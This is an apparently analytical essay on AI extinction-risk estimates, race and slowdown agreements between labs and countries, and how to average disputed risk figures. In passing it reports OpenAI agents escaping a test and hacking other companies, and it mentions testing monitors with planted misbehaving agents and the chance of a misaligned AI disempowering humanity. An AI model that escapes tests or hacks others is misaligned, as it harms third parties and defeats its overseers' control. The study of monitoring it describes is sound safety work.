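For example, if α is 20% a year, β is 10% and safety research moves at half of top speed, the two cutoffs are 5% and 10% a year. Evan Hubinger's estimate is about 1% a year, so profit-seeking firms that believed it would still race. Firms that believed Paul Christiano's estimate of 20% within a single year would hold back, but only if safety research was not already too far behind. If it was, the leader would keep racing because waiting would cost too much. Secrecy also makes restraint harder between the two cutoffs, because a firm can build a lead with models its rival hasn't seen.

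### What the AI companies asked for

An agreement that binds both sides changes the decision by lowering the chance of losing the lead. If nobody could break it, slowing down in the 4.8% example would be better at any risk above zero, apart from the cost of delay. If the rival has a 5% chance of cheating and taking the lead, the break-even is about 1%. The same formula gives the highest chance of losing the lead that a country should accept:

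| Risk from rushing | Slowing down is better if the chance of losing the lead is below |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 50% | 83% |

If the risk is 50%, an agreement to slow down is far better than none even if some parties cheat, and slowing down alone may also be far better than not slowing down. If the risk is 0.1%, a government would have to be 99.5% sure of keeping its lead for slowing down to be worthwhile.

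In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools for "deliberately pac[ing]" automated AI development. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the first signatories included Amodei, and the number of signatories later passed 1,300. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as a way to slow AI if that ever becomes necessary. People with very different risk estimates can support this work, because building ways to check an agreement costs little and commits nobody to signing one.

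In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that developers must slow the rate at which they improve AI so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. Fudenberg and Koh list Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk among those who soon voiced support. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman had already said in July that the industry might have to pace development, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked other companies.

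The leaders have good reason to want a rule that covers everyone. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses the best human scientists. When the labs race, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, a figure Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. A common limit on research computing extends the period to 69 months and cuts the risk to about 4%. If only one lab adopts the limit, the others slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less.

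Six leading AI and chip companies signed a White House accord later in September. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan therefore expects it not to slow the race, though the audits could make the work safer.

### Whether countries could keep an agreement

A common rule for American labs still leaves foreign labs free to race. In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a foreign rival that starts six months behind takes about 14 months to overtake labs that follow the coordinated limit. Some domestic rules raise the global risk. A ceiling on monthly risk lowers the risk from the leader's AI from 75% to 65% but raises the global risk from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader late in the period, when AI is most dangerous, and the rival's unregulated AI can catch up. A rule that makes researchers use months-old models, much like the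 wait in Amodei's November proposal, raises the global risk to 87%. A rule that reserves a quarter of computing power for safety and limits capability research to 5% lowers the global risk to 41%, so the design of a slowdown can matter more than whether there is one.

A 12-month pause by the leader alone cuts the global risk from 80% to 29%, almost as much as a mutual pause of the same length, which cuts it to 27%. Gan assumes that the rival gets most of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, so the rival slows down as it catches up and needs 12 months to draw level. An agreement helps mainly by allowing a longer pause. After 24 months of mutual pause, the risk is 7%. But this assumes that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's AI. If the rival carries on until it finishes too, the risk after the 24-month pause is 79%, barely below the 80% without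 a pause.

*Who Can Say No?* points out that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union, though rivals, agreed to let inspectors onto their missile sites. Abraham and colleagues also stress verification, because in their model each country wants to accelerate if it believes the other will. Amodei, however, thinks fuller global agreements on AI are unlikely.

Verification gets harder as a pause goes on. Both countries keep adding computing power, so a secret project that starts later needs less time to catch up. In Gan's example, it needs 12 months if it starts when the pause does, about 8.6 if it starts a year later and 5.7 if it starts two years later. Inspectors therefore have less time to find it, and after about 19 months the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last about 32 months, and if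 it costs twice as much, the agreement never starts. Gan chose the costs and national payoffs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts, but they suggest that cheaper inspection, which the July letter's tools could provide, would be very valuable.

The agreement also depends on the risk estimate, and those dates assume milder risks than the 75% scenario. Under that scenario's risks, a country that caught its rival cheating would at first rather keep waiting than restart such a deadly race, so its threat to restart would not deter the rival. After about six months, safety research has made racing less dangerous, so the threat becomes believable, but the agreement then lasts only until about month ten. If racing at full speed carries a 25% risk, the threat is believable from the start, but each country gains so little from the pause that it will pay for adequate monitoring for only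 about three days. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to five months.

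## What a better estimate would be worth

Whether a country should race, ban superintelligence or spend several per cent of GDP on safety can depend on whether the risk is 1% or 10%. A government might therefore want a better estimate before it decides. People who work on AI risk disagree sharply about how much that estimate would be worth.

### The exchange between Shulman and harsimony

Carl Shulman commented that he would prefer a credible estimate to billions of dollars for risk reduction, according to the forum question *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?*. Shulman also co-wrote the case for the $400 billion package, which says that rough estimates are often good enough. These positions are compatible because the AI part of that package is cheap enough to be worth funding at most of the disputed risk levels, whereas Shulman's comment is about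 harder choices, such as whether to race.

In that comment on *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, Shulman quotes the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky, who writes that if making AI safe will be very hard, funders could put huge amounts of money into persuading people and pushing for "heroic coordination". If it won't be, they could instead help the most responsible countries and labs move faster. If a funder split its money between these strategies, some of its spending would counteract the rest, so it has good reason to find out which strategy is right.

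An estimate of p(doom) is valuable because the answer might be 0.1% or 50%, and those answers call for different policies. The post's author, who writes as harsimony, was surprised that Shulman would prefer knowing for certain that p(doom) was, say, 10% to spending billions on reducing it, but nobody knows in advance that the answer will be 10%. Shulman also asked for a "broadly credible" estimate. Governments, companies and funders could all change course if they believed the same number, whereas governments and companies would carry on as before if only one funder learned the truth.

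harsimony's stronger argument is that the size of the risk matters less than how far people can change it. On this view, a funder should back every promising project, in proportion to its promise, whether the risk is 1%, 10% or 99%.

harsimony gives one threshold, a risk of 1%, as enough to settle which way a policy should go. Shulman gives none, and the forum question complains about that. Its author wanted statements such as "race if the risk is below 2%, never race if it is above 10%", and made up those figures to show what was missing. The question also mentions the researcher Joe Carlsmith, who raised his estimate from about 5% to over 10% without any obvious change in his recommendations. For a government, that revision matters only if some policy breaks even between the two figures, as some versions of the race example do.

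### When knowing the risk would change the decision

The value of information is how much learning something before making a decision is expected to improve the outcome. Suppose a government thinks the risk of extinction is equally likely to be 0.1% or 50%. A policy would halve the risk but do harm equal to 5% of the loss from extinction. For example, it might delay medicine that would have saved 400 million of the eight billion people alive. The policy's benefit exceeds its harm only if the risk is above 10%.

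The average risk is 25%, so the policy removes 12.5 percentage points in expectation and costs the equivalent of 5 points. The government should adopt it, because the expected net gain is 7.5% of the loss from extinction.

If the government could learn the true risk first, it would adopt the policy only if the risk was 50%, and would gain the equivalent of 20% of the loss from extinction. If the risk was 0.1%, it would do nothing and gain nothing. The average gain is 10%, which is about 2.5 percentage points, or 200 million lives, more than the government could expect without knowing the risk. All of this extra value comes from avoiding a policy that would do more harm than good if AI turns out to be fairly safe.

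Shulman's preference is easy to defend in this example. At an average risk of 25%, a programme would have to remove 10% of the risk to do as much good as knowing the true risk. Spending billions of dollars might achieve that, but the $10 billion measure that removes 1% of the risk would do only a tenth as much good.

The result is completely different for a cheap policy. If halving the risk costs only a thousandth of a percent of the loss, which is about $34 billion when counting only Americans, the policy breaks even at a risk of 0.002%. The government should adopt it whether the risk is 0.1% or 50%, so the truth is worth nothing, as harsimony would expect. Other costs give:

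| Cost of halving the risk, as a share of the loss from extinction | Breaks even at a risk of | Best decision without knowing | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.002% | Adopt | Nothing |
| 1% | 2% | Adopt | 0.5% |
| 5% | 10% | Adopt | 2.5% |
| 12.5% | 25% | Adopt, barely | 6.2% |
| 20% | 40% | Reject | 2.5% |
| 30% | 60% | Reject | Nothing |

Knowing the true risk is worth most when the policy breaks even near the average risk, because the government is then most likely to make an expensive mistake. It is worth nothing when the policy is so cheap or so expensive that the government would make the same decision under either possible answer.

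*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay by a health economist who posts as Froolow, says that learning whether we live in a low-risk world could save "potentially trillions of dollars" of protective infrastructure. It also says that it hardly matters for now whether the risk is 1%, 10% or 100%, because so many cost-effective measures still lack funding. These claims appear to conflict but are compatible, because the infrastructure is expensive and the unfunded measures are cheap.

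No real study would be certain to give the right answer, and even a fairly accurate one might be worthless. Suppose a study is right 80% of the time. If it finds that the risk is low, there is still a 20% chance that the risk is 50%, so the average risk is just over 10%. The government should still adopt the policy that breaks even at 10%, so the study would not change its decision. A study that is right 90% of the time is worth 1.2% of the loss from extinction, half as much as a study that is always right.

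An estimate reliable enough to satisfy both worried experts and sceptics would be extremely valuable, but nobody has shown how to produce one, and it looks out of reach at present. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the worried experts spent a median of 31 hours working through the disagreement and the sceptics spent 80, but neither group changed its view much.

### Which average to use

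The example assumes that the government acts on the arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) of 0.1% and 50%, which is about 25%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product, here about 2.2%. Since the policy breaks even at 10%, the government would adopt it using the arithmetic mean but reject it using the geometric mean, even though the evidence is the same.

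When one person is unsure which of several risk estimates is correct, the arithmetic mean is the right way to combine them. Suppose there are 2,000 possible worlds, half with a risk of 0.1% and half with a risk of 50%. On average, AI would kill everyone in one of the first thousand and 500 of the second thousand, for a total of 501 worlds, or about 25%. Using the geometric mean would give only about 45 worlds.

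A government that rejected the policy because it averaged the risk estimates with the geometric mean would give up an expected gain of 7.5% of the loss from extinction. That is three times what it could gain by learning the true risk, so choosing the right average can matter more than getting a better estimate.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* gives another reason to distrust geometric averaging, which is that it can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose three experts estimate the chances of three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of their odds, a common version of the method, gives each event a probability of about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%.

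The case for the geometric mean is stronger when it is used to combine different people's forecasts. One reader of that post reported that averaging the logarithms of the odds, which amounts to the same thing, had worked much better than an ordinary average in the cases they cared about. Another gave the example of a lottery ticket. Nine people put the chance of winning at one in 100 million, and a tenth says one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about one in 100, which would make the ticket a very good bet. The tenth person has obviously made a mistake, and a good method should mostly ignore their estimate.

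But with the geometric mean, a single sceptic could defeat almost any safety policy by claiming to be sure enough that the risk is low. If the lower estimate in the government's example fell from 0.1% to 0.0000001%, the geometric mean would fall from 2.2% to about 0.002%, while the arithmetic mean would stay at about 25%.

The two groups of 2023 gave estimates of 20% and 0.12%, which have an arithmetic mean of about 10% and a geometric mean of 1.5%. If both groups were making noisy estimates from the same understanding of AI, 1.5% might be reasonable. But they still disagreed after all those hours, so they probably understand the world differently. A government with no idea which group is right should use 10%. The example policy almost exactly breaks even at that level of risk, so finding out which group is right would be very useful.

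### Why "Dissolving AI Risk" arrives at 1.6%

Froolow's essay has the same problem on a larger scale. Froolow surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk about six steps that would all have to happen for out-of-control AI to cause a catastrophe. Multiplying the typical answers for the six steps gives an 18.7% risk of catastrophe if someone builds AGI.

Froolow then picked one person's answer for each step at random, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. One very low answer makes the product low, however high the others are. About half of the results were below 3%, while around 5% were 50% or higher. The headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, converted back into a probability.

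Commenters on the essay pointed out that the arithmetic mean of the same results is 9.65%, six times the essay's figure of 1.6%. One noted that the results gave a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute about 2.7 percentage points, so the overall probability cannot be 1.6%. This objection is decisive if the figure is used for betting or cost-benefit analysis. A safety policy that breaks even at a 5% risk would be worthwhile at 9.65% but not at 1.6%.

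Froolow replied that the choice between averages was a side issue, because no single number shows the difference between low-risk and high-risk worlds. Froolow compared this to buying a house with a 10% yearly risk of fire, then learning that the risk is 50% if a bad electrician did the wiring and 1% if somebody else did. You would indeed want to find out who did it, but until you did, 10% would still be the right risk to assume when buying insurance.

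The method may also account for some of the low-risk worlds. Mixing different people's answers works only if the steps are independent, as Froolow acknowledges. When he dropped outlying answers at a commenter's suggestion, the geometric mean rose to about 7%. Others objected that a chain of six steps leaves out other routes to the same disaster. The essay makes a stronger case for finding out which kind of world we live in than for believing that the risk is low.

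### Acting before the answer arrives

Froolow recommends preparing one plan for a high-risk world, which might give up much of AI's economic benefit, and another for a low-risk world, which might treat AI like natural pandemics. But a government has to do something before it knows which plan it needs. Suppose it would take two years to learn whether the risk is 0.1% or 50%, and that the risk and the policy's cost are both spread evenly over ten years. The policy still halves the risk and costs 5% in total:

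| What the government does | Expected gain, as a share of the loss from extinction |
|---|---|
| Adopts the policy and never learns the truth | 7.5% |
| Waits two years, then adopts it only if the risk is high | 8% |
| Adopts it now and repeals it after two years if the risk is low | 9.5% |
| Knows the truth from the start | 10% |

The government can get most of the value of knowing the risk by adopting the policy now and studying the risk at the same time. Waiting for the study's result before acting is much less attractive. If the result took more than about two and a half years, the government would do better to adopt the policy now without ever learning the result.

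One commenter under harsimony's post compared humanity to someone in a car with failed brakes, rolling towards a cliff. The commenter argued that this person urgently needs to know whether there is a minute left or ten days, but that the exact chance of dying in the fall matters only as motivation. The commenter is right that time spent on estimates can leave less time to act. But the comparison only works if everyone can see the cliff, and many people who put the risk at 0.1% would say that the road is nearly flat.

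Adopting a policy now is best only if the government can in practice repeal it later. A reporting rule is easy to repeal, but a surveillance system or a large new agency may be harder to remove, and a launch of superintelligence is harder still to undo. Uncertainty about the risk is therefore a better reason to delay a launch than to delay a regulation, though deaths during the delay still count against waiting.

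### Evidence about what works

harsimony's point about how far people can change the risk suggests studying policies instead of p(doom). In the example, this could be worth just as much. Suppose the government knows that the risk is 25%, but thinks the policy is equally likely to remove all of it or none of it. Learning which would again be worth 2.5% of the loss from extinction.

When a funder has to choose between programmes, evidence about their effectiveness is worth more than a better estimate of the risk. Suppose two research programmes cost the same, and one would remove 1% of the risk and the other 3%, but nobody knows which is which. Picking at random would remove 2% on average, and picking correctly would remove 3%. The same programme is better whether the risk is 0.1% or 50%, so even a perfect estimate of p(doom) would not help the funder choose.

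The decision may also not depend on the size of the risk if the policy is much less effective when the risk is high. If the policy removed half of a 0.1% risk but only a twentieth of a 50% risk, because the problem would be nearly hopeless in that case, it would remove at most 2.5 percentage points. It would never be worth a cost of 5%, so the government could reject it without knowing the risk.

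Researchers can study some of this directly, for instance by planting misbehaving AI agents in a test and counting how many a monitoring system catches. That count is only weak evidence of the share of extinction risk that monitoring removes, but people with different estimates of p(doom) can at least check the results.

Research on whether people could contain a powerful misaligned AI would help to settle how large the risk is, and would also show whether money spent on containment is likely to work. In Froolow's survey, the self-described experts put the chance that a misaligned AI with the power to cause a lot of damage would go on to disempower humanity at about 76%, compared with 57% among all respondents. This difference explained almost all of the gap between the experts' estimate of the overall risk and everyone else's.

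### How numbers affect public support

A risk estimate can change how many people support a policy even when it should not change the policy. One forum commenter, who puts the chance of doom from superintelligence at about 90%, complains that many people are willing to go ahead if the risk is "only" 10%. The commenter makes a point of saying 90% because very few people will accept a risk that high.

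Another commenter suggested that people who accept a 10% risk might just have different values, such as caring less about the future. That is plausible for the decision to build superintelligence. In Jones's model, someone with θ = 2 should accept a risk of up to 29% if AI would halve the death rate. But accepting a 10% risk is no reason to oppose cheap precautions. At that level, a $10 billion research programme would be worth its cost if it eliminated about 1/34,000 of the risk.

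Estimates can also show why two people disagree. The host of a series of debates on AI risk recalls that one between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball became much clearer once Tegmark put the risk at over 90% and Ball put it at under 0.1%. The host thinks an estimate may convey only about one bit of useful information, which is whether the person giving it is between 10% and 90% or is very confident either way.

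Others think the question does more harm than good. *Stop talking about p(doom)* argues that the term is ambiguous, persuades hardly anyone and has become a way to signal group membership. A commenter added that the term makes people fatalistic because it presents the risk as fixed, when the risk depends on what they do. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* objects that asking people for off-the-cuff numbers wrongly implies that those numbers matter a lot, and advises against stating an estimate more precisely than one can justify.

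People can support action without a numerical estimate of the risk. *williamkiely's Shortform* quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on why he signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Hassabis said "we have no idea what the percentage chance is", but wanted credible people to oppose the view that there was no risk at all. That was enough reason to sign a statement that committed nobody to any expense, but it would not be enough to justify a ban or a budget of several per cent of GDP.

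Campaigners who choose the most persuasive number would also make it harder to produce a widely believed estimate, because sceptics could dismiss it as advocacy. For cheap policies, they could avoid this problem by giving the break-even probability instead. A reporting rule that costs $1 billion a year and removes 1% of the risk is worth having if the yearly chance of extinction is above about one in 34,000, and even someone who thinks the risk is as low as 10% over a decade can agree that the chance is higher than that.
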